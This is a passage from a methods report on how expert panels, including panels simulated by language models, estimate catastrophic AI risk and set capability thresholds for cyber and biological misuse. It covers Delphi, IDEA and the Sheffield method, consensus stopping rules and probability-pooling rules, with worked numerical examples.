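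Small errors also multiply. If the experts' estimates are 20 percent too high at each of six steps, the final answer is about three times what it should be. Breaking a known attack into steps also doesn't reveal attacks that nobody has thought of. Even so, the separate estimates show where the experts disagree. If everyone gives similar numbers except at step 3, the organisers know to investigate that step next.

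### From a limit on risk to a capability threshold

The same calculation can also start with the amount of harm society will accept and work back to the capability that would produce it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends this approach to companies. A company first sets a limit on risk, then maps the paths by which a model could lead to harm. Finally, it works out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and makes those its capability thresholds.

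Suppose a model is allowed to add at most 100 expected deaths a year, and it helps only with step 3. In the example with one route through step 2, the model reaches that limit when it raises the chance of completing step 3 from 25 to 37.5 percent. With three routes, it reaches the limit at about 30 percent. Two groups of experts who agreed about what the model can do at step 3 and how much risk to accept would therefore set different thresholds if they disagreed about the number of routes through step 2.

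Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting from risk. Capability thresholds that a company sets without estimating risk may allow far more danger in one field than in another. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. They add that companies have tended to ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe when setting thresholds, and to neglect how likely that is. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if few people want to carry out an attack or society has good defences.

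For comparison, the American limit for catastrophic failure of an aircraft is 1 in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. Koessler and colleagues accept this and conclude that risk limits should inform capability thresholds without determining them. They also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the example, a company that wanted a later threshold could get one without lying about its model, by choosing experts who believed there was only one route through step 2.

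### What this method achieved for cyberattack

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a minimum threshold that every company could share. Cyberattack was the easier field because it has a lot of evidence, including breach reports, catalogues of software flaws and simulated networks where testers can watch a model attempt an intrusion.

Anterola and colleagues report an estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about 68 billion dollars of damage a year. About 73 percent of this came from common crimes that need little skill, such as phishing. The estimate includes no benefit to defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. This assumption is probably least realistic for the common crimes. If better defences cancelled all the added damage from those crimes, about 18 billion dollars would remain. Anterola and colleagues compare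 these totals with the damage figure of 1 billion dollars in California's SB 53, but that figure applies to a single incident, while the estimates cover a year of many incidents.

The damage totals are much less certain than they look. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers for the separate types of crime so that the baseline would add up to 500 billion dollars, and they acknowledge that the large share from low-skill crime is a modelling choice. They took the chance of success for each step of a network takeover from an earlier study of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the only scenario in that study that a panel of human experts had examined. Even careful expert estimates for one kind of attack may not apply to another. The earlier study found that AI helped most with getting in and running malicious code, but in simulated takeovers, models got stuck later, when moving through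 the network and extracting data. Multiplying the borrowed numbers gives about an 8 percent chance of success, and plausible changes to the two later steps move this between 5 and 12 percent. Anterola and colleagues treat the result as a placeholder and leave it out of their damage totals.

The threshold they propose doesn't depend on any of these figures. A model reaches the lowest level if it completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least once, using a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. The budget has to be fixed because models do better with more computation. No model in their comparison from before April 2026 had completed the whole attack. That month GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and, in the more recent of two evaluations, Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI treated its model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply. Under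 the proposed shared threshold, both models would have triggered stronger safeguards.

This is an achievement, because outsiders can run the test and the result doesn't depend on whose opinion of "meaningful" help prevails. But the statistics have a flaw. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, to stop a single lucky attempt from deciding the result. That lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success (for 1 success in 10 attempts, it is about 0.25 percent), so one lucky attempt would still trigger the rule. That may be a sensible precaution, but simply requiring one success would have the same effect.

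The rule also does not specify how much harm follows from a completed attack. Anterola and colleagues chose the boundary between no completed attacks and some because crossing it is visible and hard to dispute. Their estimate of expected harm helps explain why the change matters, but the threshold would be the same if the estimate were ten times lower.

### Why there was no number for biology

In biology, Anterola and colleagues did not put a number on any of the three terms. The number of sophisticated modern attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success is hypothetical. If experts overestimate how often hackers get into company networks, breach reports can eventually show the error. No comparable record exists for biological attacks, so better questions can make experts' estimates clearer but can't show that they are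 right.

The tests of models don't fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covered an attack from beginning to end, that several organisations had validated, and on which models could still score higher, but found none. Models already score near the maximum on some tests of planning and background knowledge. The steps that depend on materials, equipment and practical skill are harder to test and may limit attackers more than planning and knowledge do.

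Trials with people come closer, but their results are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trials, participants who had Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, and Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. A plan's score also doesn't measure its chance of success. Doubling the score might barely change that chance if a team would still fail in the laboratory.

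Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran a related exercise in 2024. Some teams planned attacks using only the internet, while others also used the language models of the time. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The judges scored whole plans, so the results don't show which steps the models helped with.

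Anterola and colleagues say there is still no set of expert estimates for each step, with ranges and a stated baseline, that several companies would accept. They describe a future trigger that would be based on a high percentile of these estimates once they are combined. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem, with SaferAI in charge of modelling the risk.

They also leave such a panel to settle two disagreements among experts: whether success at one step makes success at the next more likely, and whether two of the six stages in their model really have alternative routes. Each can change the result by a large factor, as in the invented example. Automation may make the practical steps easier over time, so estimates for these steps would need regular revision.

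### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Experts can also estimate the overall risk from biology directly, without working through each step. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, collected such estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests.

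The median expert estimated a 0.3 percent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5 percent when the institute asked experts to assume that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4 percent when they also assumed compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger safeguards on AI models.

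These questions are much better than asking whether a model helps significantly, because they specify an outcome, a time period and a condition that testers can check. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025, according to tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that helped create the troubleshooting test. Later models have scored higher. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on the same test, compared with an average of 22 percent for human experts.

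The estimate of 1.5 percent could still be right despite the mistake about timing, because virologists may know how dangerous a capability would be without knowing how quickly AI is improving. It would have been reasonable to ask different people about each. But the mistake makes the estimate harder to use. Someone who expected the capability in the 2030s may have imagined it arriving along with cheap laboratory robots and other advances, and might have given a lower figure for a world with the test result but none of those advances. Organisers could avoid this problem by giving the year and describing what else has changed.

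Experts also disagree about what the test result means. The median expert associated it with a fivefold increase in risk. Anterola and colleagues would treat expert-level performance on the test as necessary for their biological threshold but not enough to trigger it, because answering questions about laboratory problems doesn't show that a model helps with the practical steps where attackers get stuck. If they are right, the 1.5 percent estimate may be too high. Separate estimates for each step would help settle this, but they are missing for biology.

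### Which experts a panel needs

Each part of the calculation requires different knowledge. For biology, Anterola and colleagues want people who can judge how much real-world help a test score implies, specialists in biological weapons who can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and biodefence practitioners who know how well existing barriers work. Virologists have no special knowledge of how many groups want to attack, so a panel also needs people who study terrorism (the US government's bioterrorism risk assessment also relied on expert opinion about this). People who teach beginners in a laboratory would be useful too, because they have seen how novices fail, which a leading scientist may have forgotten.

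Not every panellist should answer every question. If only two members of a twelve-person panel know about terrorist recruitment, the average of all twelve answers on the number of attempts mostly reflects the guesses of the other ten. If the organisers ask only those two, the estimate depends on two people who may share a blind spot. A compromise is to have the two specialists give the numbers and the other ten comment on their reasoning.

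Secrecy makes recruitment harder. Some of the relevant knowledge is classified, and some is unclassified but too dangerous to publish. A panellist with a security clearance may have an excellent reason for a high estimate but be unable to share it, so the others must either trust the estimate or ignore it. Restricting the panel to people with clearance solves this problem but leaves a small group, often with similar careers, whose reasoning the public can't examine. Organisers can publish the wording of the questions and the spread of the answers while keeping the reasons private, but outsiders then can't judge whether the reasons are good.

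Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid, and not only among a company's own staff. Outside consultants may hope for more work from the company, while organisations that warn about biological risk depend on donors who are worried about it. Excluding everyone with such an interest would rule out many of the people who know the most about AI models or weapons. It seems more practical to have panellists declare their interests, to have someone other than the company choose them, and to check whether those with ties to the industry give different answers from the rest.

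### Ten experts can count as two

Shared mistakes are a problem for expert panels as well as for Anthropic's staff surveys. For example, the virologists on a panel may make the same mistakes if they trained in the same laboratories and received the same briefing from the company.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that there are n equally accurate experts and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. If each expert's error has variance v, the error of their average has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m fully independent experts would have variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts to which the panel is equivalent:

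Effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten experts with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | Upper limit for any panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, a group of any size provides no more information than two independent experts. The 16 Anthropic employees who answered the survey about Claude Opus 4.6 would count as about 1.9 independent experts. Only three experts gave feedback on Claude Mythos 5.1's help with chemical weapons, and they would count as 1.5.

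The formula gives a good reason to recruit experts from different places. Adding an eleventh expert of the same kind raises the effective number of experts from 1.82 to 1.83, while adding one whose errors are unrelated to the others' raises it to about 2.2, even if all eleven are weighted equally. This holds only if the new expert is as accurate as the rest. Someone who knows nothing about the subject would add variety but might make the panel worse.

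Nobody knows r for questions about biological attacks. Organisers can't infer it from how closely the experts agree, since the experts may all be right. They can estimate it from questions whose answers they already know, if the experts' errors on those questions resemble their errors on the questions that matter. Even without an estimate, the formula shows why "nine out of ten experts" shouldn't be counted as nine separate pieces of evidence.

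### Who should set the threshold

Choosing people to estimate a risk is a different task from choosing people to decide how much of it to accept. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, worked with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to ask specialists who should set thresholds. They invited 379 people in September and October 2024, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Of those invited, 166 took part, and between 126 and 128 answered the questions about who should set thresholds.

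The participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average ratings for who should set thresholds were:

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

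Relying on AI companies alone got the lowest rating of the survey's 98 statements. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process got the second highest, 1.54. Participants still wanted input from companies, which they rated 1.12, compared with 1.43 for input from academic and research institutions and 0.66 for input from the public. Some worried that the public, including the people most at risk, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

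Schuett and colleagues found less support for any particular way of justifying a threshold. Basing risk thresholds on expert opinion scored 0.63, borrowing them from other industries scored 0.61, and weighing costs against benefits scored 0.59. Using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, scored 0.56. Participants were neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on deployment.

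Respondents from the private sector were, on average, slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the other respondents were in favour (0.70). They also gave less support to requiring companies to tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These differences might reflect their interests or practical experience that the others lacked, and they might also be partly due to chance. The private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that the group had only about twelve people.

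The survey has other limits. Participants chose whether to respond, and nearly half of those who gave a location lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied it.

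## Running the rounds and deciding when to stop asking

Once organisers have chosen a panel and written the questions, they must decide how much the experts should hear from each other. An expert who answers alone may not know about an experiment that a colleague has read. In an ordinary meeting she would hear about it, but she might also defer to the most senior person in the room.

Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method are ways for experts to share information without one person dominating. Organisers also have to watch for anchoring, where experts stay too close to the first number they think of or hear, and overconfidence, where they give ranges so narrow that the true answer often falls outside them.

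### Delphi

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s. The panellists are anonymous to each other and never meet. Each answers the questions alone, usually giving reasons. The organisers then send everyone a summary that might include the median answer, the spread and the main arguments on each side, and everyone answers again.

Anonymity protects well against dominance, because nobody knows which answer came from a famous professor and people can change their minds without losing face. Delphi is weaker against anchoring, because a panellist may stick to her own first answer, and the summary gives her the group's answer as a second anchor. The basic method doesn't address overconfidence, since panellists can exchange ranges that are too narrow in every round.

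MacFarlane and Zierhut (2025), in *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, explain that a panellist who sees only numbers in the summary learns that her answer is unusual but not why others disagree. If she then moves towards the group, the cause is more likely to be pressure than persuasion. The paper also cites evidence that minorities move towards the majority even when the majority is wrong, and that later rounds don't always improve on the first. People who are confident in their expertise change their answers less, which improves the result only if the confident people tend to be right.

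Delphi is also slow. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. A panel that starts work when a company releases a model may finish after the company replaces it, so it makes more sense to ask about a level of capability than about a particular model.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first research the question and give a private estimate. They then see everyone's estimates without names and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to share evidence and to notice when they have understood the question differently. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

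The discussion lets experts correct misunderstandings faster than written summaries do. It also brings back the risk that a persuasive speaker will sway the others, but experts give their final answers privately, so a quiet expert can still ignore him.

IDEA deals with overconfidence through a question in four steps:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the answer could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
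3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true answer lies between your lowest and highest numbers?

Asking for the extremes first makes the expert consider reasons for low and high answers before she has a best guess to defend. In the fourth step, she rates her confidence in the range she has given, which people seem to find easier than producing a range to fit a confidence level someone else chose.

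The organisers can then rescale everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 2, a highest of 10 and a best guess of 4, and is 60 percent confident in her range. To get an 80 percent range, the organisers multiply the distance from her best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 4 − 2 × 1.33, or about 1.3, and the upper end becomes 4 + 6 × 1.33, or about 12. This is only a rule of thumb, and it can produce impossible values such as a negative number of deaths.

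Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing overconfidence in the interval judgments of experts*, tested the four-step question on epidemiologists and ecologists in three small studies. Ranges that should have contained the true answer 80 percent of the time did so about 68 percent of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but the researchers found they were less so than when asked directly for an 80 percent range.

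### The Sheffield method

In the Sheffield method, a small group meets with a trained facilitator and ends with one shared answer. Each expert first writes down a private judgment, starting with the plausible limits to avoid anchoring on a central estimate. She then gives a value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and splits the range on each side of it into two equally likely parts. The facilitator shows everyone's answers as curves, and the group discusses why they differ.

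The experts then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after listening to the whole discussion. This is easier than agreeing with each other. If one expert thinks that 5 teams in 1,000 would succeed and another thinks 40 would, neither has to give in. Both may accept that a sensible listener would be unsure who was right and would have a wide range that covers both answers. The method discourages overconfidence if the group takes the observer seriously.

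The main danger with the Sheffield method is that one member will dominate, because the group settles the final answer aloud. MacFarlane and Zierhut describe the same problem with the nominal group technique, another face-to-face method, where the outcome depends heavily on the facilitator's skill and the members' willingness to follow the rules. Organisers should keep the private first answers, because without them nobody can later tell whether the shared answer came from one forceful member.

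It is hard to say which of the three methods is most accurate on questions like those about AI thresholds, because people mostly use them when data are scarce and so rarely find out who was right. For a panel on biological risk, IDEA seems the best default because experts can explain their reasoning to each other and then give second estimates privately, which preserves any remaining disagreement.

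### Four stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. Panellists know in advance how much time they will need, and organisers can't stop early just because they like the latest result. But panellists may still be changing their minds when the last round ends.

A second rule stops the panel when a set percentage of its members agree. This suits statements that people accept or reject. For numerical estimates, the organisers also have to decide how close two answers must be to count as agreement, and a loose definition can make almost any set of answers qualify.

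Organisers can instead wait for a narrow spread, often measured by the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers and ignores the top and bottom quarters. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* registered a rule in advance that required an interquartile range of at most 2 and a median of at least 6. A reviewer noticed that two items had each received a 1, the strongest possible disagreement, and asked why the rule set no minimum. The spread can also look narrow when experts disagree widely about a small probability. Estimates of 0.1 percent and 1 percent are less than one percentage point apart, but the second implies ten times as many disasters as the first.

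The fourth rule, stability, is to stop when answers barely change between rounds. Organisers might require the average to move by no more than 0.2 points on a rating scale. According to *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*, one panel stopped when a Wilcoxon signed-rank test found no significant difference between its last two rounds. This is risky with a small panel because the test can miss large changes. If five of twelve experts cut their estimates by 90% and the other seven don't move, the usual version of this test gives a p-value of 0.0625, above the conventional limit of 0.05, so the panel would count as stable.

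A big advantage of stability over percentage agreement and narrow spread is that a panel can meet it while still disagreeing. Some methodologists therefore recommend waiting until answers are stable before measuring how much panelists agree.

### How researchers define consensus

Health researchers use Delphi often, and reviews show that they apply these rules loosely. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) examined 287 studies. Of these, 30 percent stopped after a fixed number of rounds, 23 percent when they reached consensus and 9 percent when answers were stable (some used more than one rule). In 46 percent, the rule was unclear or missing.

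Eighty-one percent of the studies defined consensus as percentage agreement. The most common cut-offs were 70, 75 and 80 percent, but cut-offs ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The studies also differed in what they counted as agreement. On a five-point scale, some counted only people who chose the same point, while others combined neighbouring points such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* notes that "consensus" can mean either that the panel accepts a statement or that the panellists' ratings are close together. If everyone rates "this model significantly helps novices" at 3 out of 5, the panel has consensus only in the second sense, because it has neither accepted nor rejected the statement.

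Only 36 percent of the studies Schifano and Niederberger reviewed reported defining consensus in advance. Three percent defined it afterwards, and 61 percent gave no clear answer. Some of that 61 percent probably defined it beforehand and forgot to mention it. But the review excluded studies that gave no usable definition, so the field as a whole does worse than these figures suggest.

Older reviews differ on how often Delphi studies define consensus in advance. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies, of which 98 claimed to assess consensus, 72 defined it and 64 defined it in advance. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, a review of reviews, gives the last figure as 88.9 percent, which is 64 out of 72 and so excludes the studies with no definition. The other reviews it covers found between 43 and 47 percent.

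The definition of consensus can determine whether a panel reaches it. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, applied 25 published definitions to the same sets of Delphi data. Depending on the definition, between 0 and 84 percent of items reached consensus. A company that chose its definition after seeing the answers could therefore report that its experts agreed or that they disagreed, and cite a published definition to support either claim. Publishing the definition before the first round would prevent this with almost no effort.

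### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Experts can agree because they share a mistake, as the previous section explained, or simply because they want to finish the survey.

Stopping as soon as agreement appears makes the problem worse, because only the majority can win, and it gets several chances. Suppose a panel of twelve stops when 75 percent agree. If eight members (67 percent) think a model is below a threshold, the panel continues. If one dissenter then gives way in the next round because she is tired of being in the minority, nine of twelve agree and the panel stops. If instead someone leaves the majority, the panel continues and everyone comes under pressure again.

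Agreement can even rise when nobody changes their mind. If two of the four dissenters leave, the majority becomes eight out of ten, or 80 percent, and the panel reaches consensus. Losing two people is realistic. Among studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review whose panels didn't grow, the final panel was on average 19 percent smaller than the first, or about two people in twelve.

A summary that tells panellists how close they are to consensus may add to the pressure to agree. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's view when they heard that more than 75 percent already agreed.

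Organisers can reduce these effects by holding at least one more round after agreement first appears, with written reasons from both sides and no mention of the target. They should invite everyone back, including people who missed a round, and compare the first answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed. They should keep asking about items on which people agree. Many studies drop these items to save time, and then can't check whether the agreement would have lasted.

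### When a stable panel has two camps

Here is an invented example. Twelve experts estimate how many of 1,000 determined teams would succeed with help from a new model.

| | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six experts who think lack of hands-on skill would still stop most teams | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 |
| Six experts who think the model could coach teams through the practical work | 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 70 | 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 65 |
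| Average of all twelve | 29 | 28.7 |
| Median of all twelve | 22 | 22 |

The answers are very stable, and a fourth round would probably waste time. But half the panel thinks the number is at most 4 and the other half thinks it is at least 40, so nobody on the panel believes it is 22 or 29.

The median is also very sensitive to a single expert dropping out. If one of the experts with a high estimate leaves after round 3, the median of the remaining eleven falls to 4, and if one with a low estimate leaves instead, it rises to 40.

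The organisers should report that the panel is stable and divided. They should publish all twelve final estimates without names, or at least the size and range of each group, along with the reasons for each view. They should also show how many people moved between rounds and in which direction, and whether those who dropped out came mostly from one side. If they publish a combined figure as well, they should put it next to the two groups' figures. In medicine, *Study protocol for developing deprescribing clinical practice guidelines* describes a similar plan to list statements that never reach consensus under the heading "Areas of Debate".

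Finding out what the experts disagree about would also help. The organisers could ask everyone to answer twice more, first assuming that the model can coach people through practical work and then assuming that it can't. If all twelve roughly agree with one another under each assumption, the whole dispute is about coaching, and a laboratory trial with novices might settle it. If they still disagree, there must be another reason, and the organisers can look for it before anyone pays for a trial.

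### A Delphi study of the bioweapons threat

In 2015, Boddie and colleagues published a Delphi study in *Science* on the threat from biological weapons. Their 59 participants included past and present US government officials, academics and people from industry, with backgrounds in biology, medicine, public health, national security and international affairs. The participants answered anonymously, read each other's answers and could then change their own.

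For one question, participants estimated the chance of a large-scale biological weapons attack, affecting at least 100 people, within ten years. Their answers ranged from 1 to 100 percent and averaged 57.5 percent, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced in Climateer Invest's *Risk* (2015). People with a background in biology gave lower estimates, and baby boomers were more likely than younger participants to give high ones. Participants also disagreed widely about who would carry out an attack, though they generally thought a covert attack was more likely than an open attack by a state.

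The Ars Technica report gives a single range, so it doesn't show how far apart the participants were before they read each other's answers. If they began just as far apart, the exchange did little to bring them closer together. If some changed their answers from 30 percent to 60 percent, it would matter whether they did so because of an argument or because of the group's average.

An average of 57.5 percent over ten years is equivalent to about 8 percent a year if the risk is the same every year. Using this as the panel's view would be a mistake, because a participant who answered 1 percent and one who answered 100 percent would probably want completely different policies, and an average of the two would satisfy neither.

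Part of the spread may have come from experts reading the word "affecting" differently. The 2001 anthrax letters infected 22 people in the United States, but thousands more took antibiotics as a precaution. One expert could count that as an attack affecting fewer than 100 people, and another as one affecting thousands. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, announced in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, avoids this problem by counting deaths.

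In the next ten years, there was no confirmed attack of the kind Boddie and colleagues described. Anyone who answered 100 percent was therefore wrong, unless an attack remained secret. But we can't tell from this whether 1 percent or 50 percent was the better estimate, because a decade without an attack is consistent with both.

### Panels simulated by language models

Since human panels are slow and expensive, some researchers have tried replacing the experts with AI. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) simulated panels of five experts by giving one language model five personas, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. Each simulated expert gave an estimate with reasons. The model then wrote an anonymous summary, and the simulated experts revised their answers.

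Lorenz and Fritz first tested whether experts simulated by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 could estimate known results from three benchmarks that measure how well AI agents perform cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the other results and descriptions of the agents. The estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the true results, where 1 is perfect.

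The errors were also small, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee, because every estimate could still be twice too large. In a later version of the paper, the average error on the Cybench benchmark was just under 5 percentage points. When the models had to recall the results without seeing the others, their errors were 13 to 19 points, so memory can't explain most of the success.

Filling a gap in a table is still easier than estimating the risk of an attack, because it partly relies on spotting patterns. On one benchmark, the correlation was about 0.82 even when the researchers removed the names of the agents and the tasks. The simulated experts also answered only once in this test, so it doesn't show that rounds of feedback make them more accurate.

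The second test used human panels from a pilot study by SaferAI, which followed the IDEA protocol. Cybersecurity experts had estimated the chance of successfully developing malware with help from AI models of different abilities. The baseline without an AI model was 25 percent. Two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel, which went through both rounds, differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points.

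GPT-5.1 resembled the first human panel, so it must have differed from the second by at least 11.6 points. Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the first panel by 12.8 points. Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth, so nobody knows whether resembling the first was good.

The five simulated experts were also much less diverse than their descriptions suggest. When all five were given the same description, a generic superforecaster, the panel's estimates changed by only 2 to 3 points. Lorenz and Fritz concluded that the Delphi structure matters more than the experts' backgrounds. A simpler explanation is that all five were the same model and made the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the five would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts by the formula in the previous section.

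Using a different model can change the answer far more. In a comparison with a human study of ransomware, the panels estimated how many groups would carry out attacks if they had a very capable AI model, given a baseline of 10 groups without one. The median estimate was 30 for the human experts, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1.

Simulated experts can also conform. One question in the ransomware study was meant to cover only victims who pay, and the amount they paid before any help from AI was about 550,000 dollars. Four of the five Opus experts also counted victims who pay nothing, and gave answers of 170,000 to 180,000 dollars. The fifth understood the question correctly and answered 575,000. After reading a summary that described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, it cut its answer to 275,000 because it was an outlier, which brought the panel closer to agreement but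 removed the only answer based on a correct reading of the question.

Lorenz and Fritz accept that good benchmark results and agreement with humans can't prove a simulated panel is right about real attacks, where defenders respond and plans go wrong. They tested the method mainly on cybersecurity and recommend checking it in other fields before relying on it there. Biology may be harder, because much of what stops a novice in a laboratory is a lack of practical knowledge that people seldom write down.

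Simulated panels look useful for testing questions before human experts see them. Repeating the SaferAI exercise with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69. When Lorenz and Fritz rewrote the confusing ransom question, every simulated expert understood it as intended. Their first estimates for the weakest AI model were all within 6 percent of $550,000.

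## Combining the answers into one number

Experts usually still disagree after the last round, so a company that wants a single figure has to choose a rule for combining their estimates. When the probabilities are small, this choice can determine whether safeguards take effect.

Suppose five experts put the probability that a new model has crossed a capability threshold at 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 30 percent. The company has promised to start safeguards if the combined probability is at least 5 percent.

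### Four common rules

The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts:

Mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

In the example this is 38.5 / 5, or 7.7 percent.

The median is the middle answer, 2 percent.

A trimmed mean leaves out the same number of answers at each end and averages the rest. Leaving out the lowest answer, 0.5 percent, and the highest, 30 percent, gives about 2.7 percent. If the organisers drop only the 30, the result is about 2.1 percent, but that isn't neutral, because removing the highest answer can never raise the average.

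The geometric mean of odds takes more work. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 30 percent becomes 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The organisers convert each answer to odds (o), multiply the odds together, take the nth root and convert back:

Pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The pooled odds are about 0.030, which gives 2.9 percent. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as the logarithmic pool. (Organisers can also give some experts more weight than others, for example because they did better on seed questions. The weights here are equal.)

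Only the mean of all five answers reaches 5 percent, so anyone who chose the rule for combining the answers after seeing them would also be choosing the outcome. The table shows how changing one expert's answer affects each result.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer is 60%, not 30% | Lowest answer is 0.005%, not 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 7.7% | 13.7% | 7.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
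| Trimmed mean (without highest and lowest) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Mean without the highest | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 3.7% | 1.2% |

If the lowest answer becomes a hundred times lower, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by more than half. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this sensitivity to low probabilities as an advantage of logarithmic pooling, and it is one if the expert has a good reason for her low answer. But if she answers exactly zero, the pooled probability is also zero, even if everyone else says 90 percent. Organisers who use this rule therefore have to set a lowest permitted answer, and their choice affects the result.

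Dishonest experts can also exploit each rule differently. On a panel of five, an expert who wants safeguards can guarantee a mean of at least 5 percent by answering 25 percent. An expert who wants to avoid safeguards can lower the mean only a little, but can greatly lower the geometric mean of odds by giving a probability close to zero.

### What the highest answer might mean

The right treatment of the 30 percent answer depends on why the expert gave it.

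The expert with the highest estimate may know something the others don't. Perhaps she watched the model complete a task that they think it can't do. In that case the best estimate may be 30 percent or higher, and all the rules give too low a number, though the mean comes closest. The organisers should ask her to share the evidence and let everyone answer again. If it is too secret to share, they have to decide how far to trust her.

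An expert may have made a mistake, such as misreading a test result. The median and the trimmed mean work well in this case because they limit how far one bad answer can shift the combined number.

Or she may have read the question differently, in which case the disagreement isn't about the model. If she counts any time saved as significant help and the others don't, she is answering a different question, and no formula can fix that. Suppose she answers 3 percent once the organisers explain what they meant. The mean then falls from 7.7 to 2.3 percent.

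Often nobody can tell which explanation is right, and the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the mean then. If one of the five experts has the correct probability, the other four estimates add no information, and all five experts are equally likely to be the one who is right, then the probability to act on is exactly the mean.

Commenters on the essay show that the numbers alone are not enough to judge whether the mean is a good estimate. Suppose nine people say an event has a 1 in 100 million chance and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100. If the event is winning a lottery, the tenth person is wrong and the mean is absurdly high. Now suppose the event is catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine people might have guessed from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looked it up and found it in every known variant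 of the virus that causes COVID-19. In that case, the same mean is much too low.

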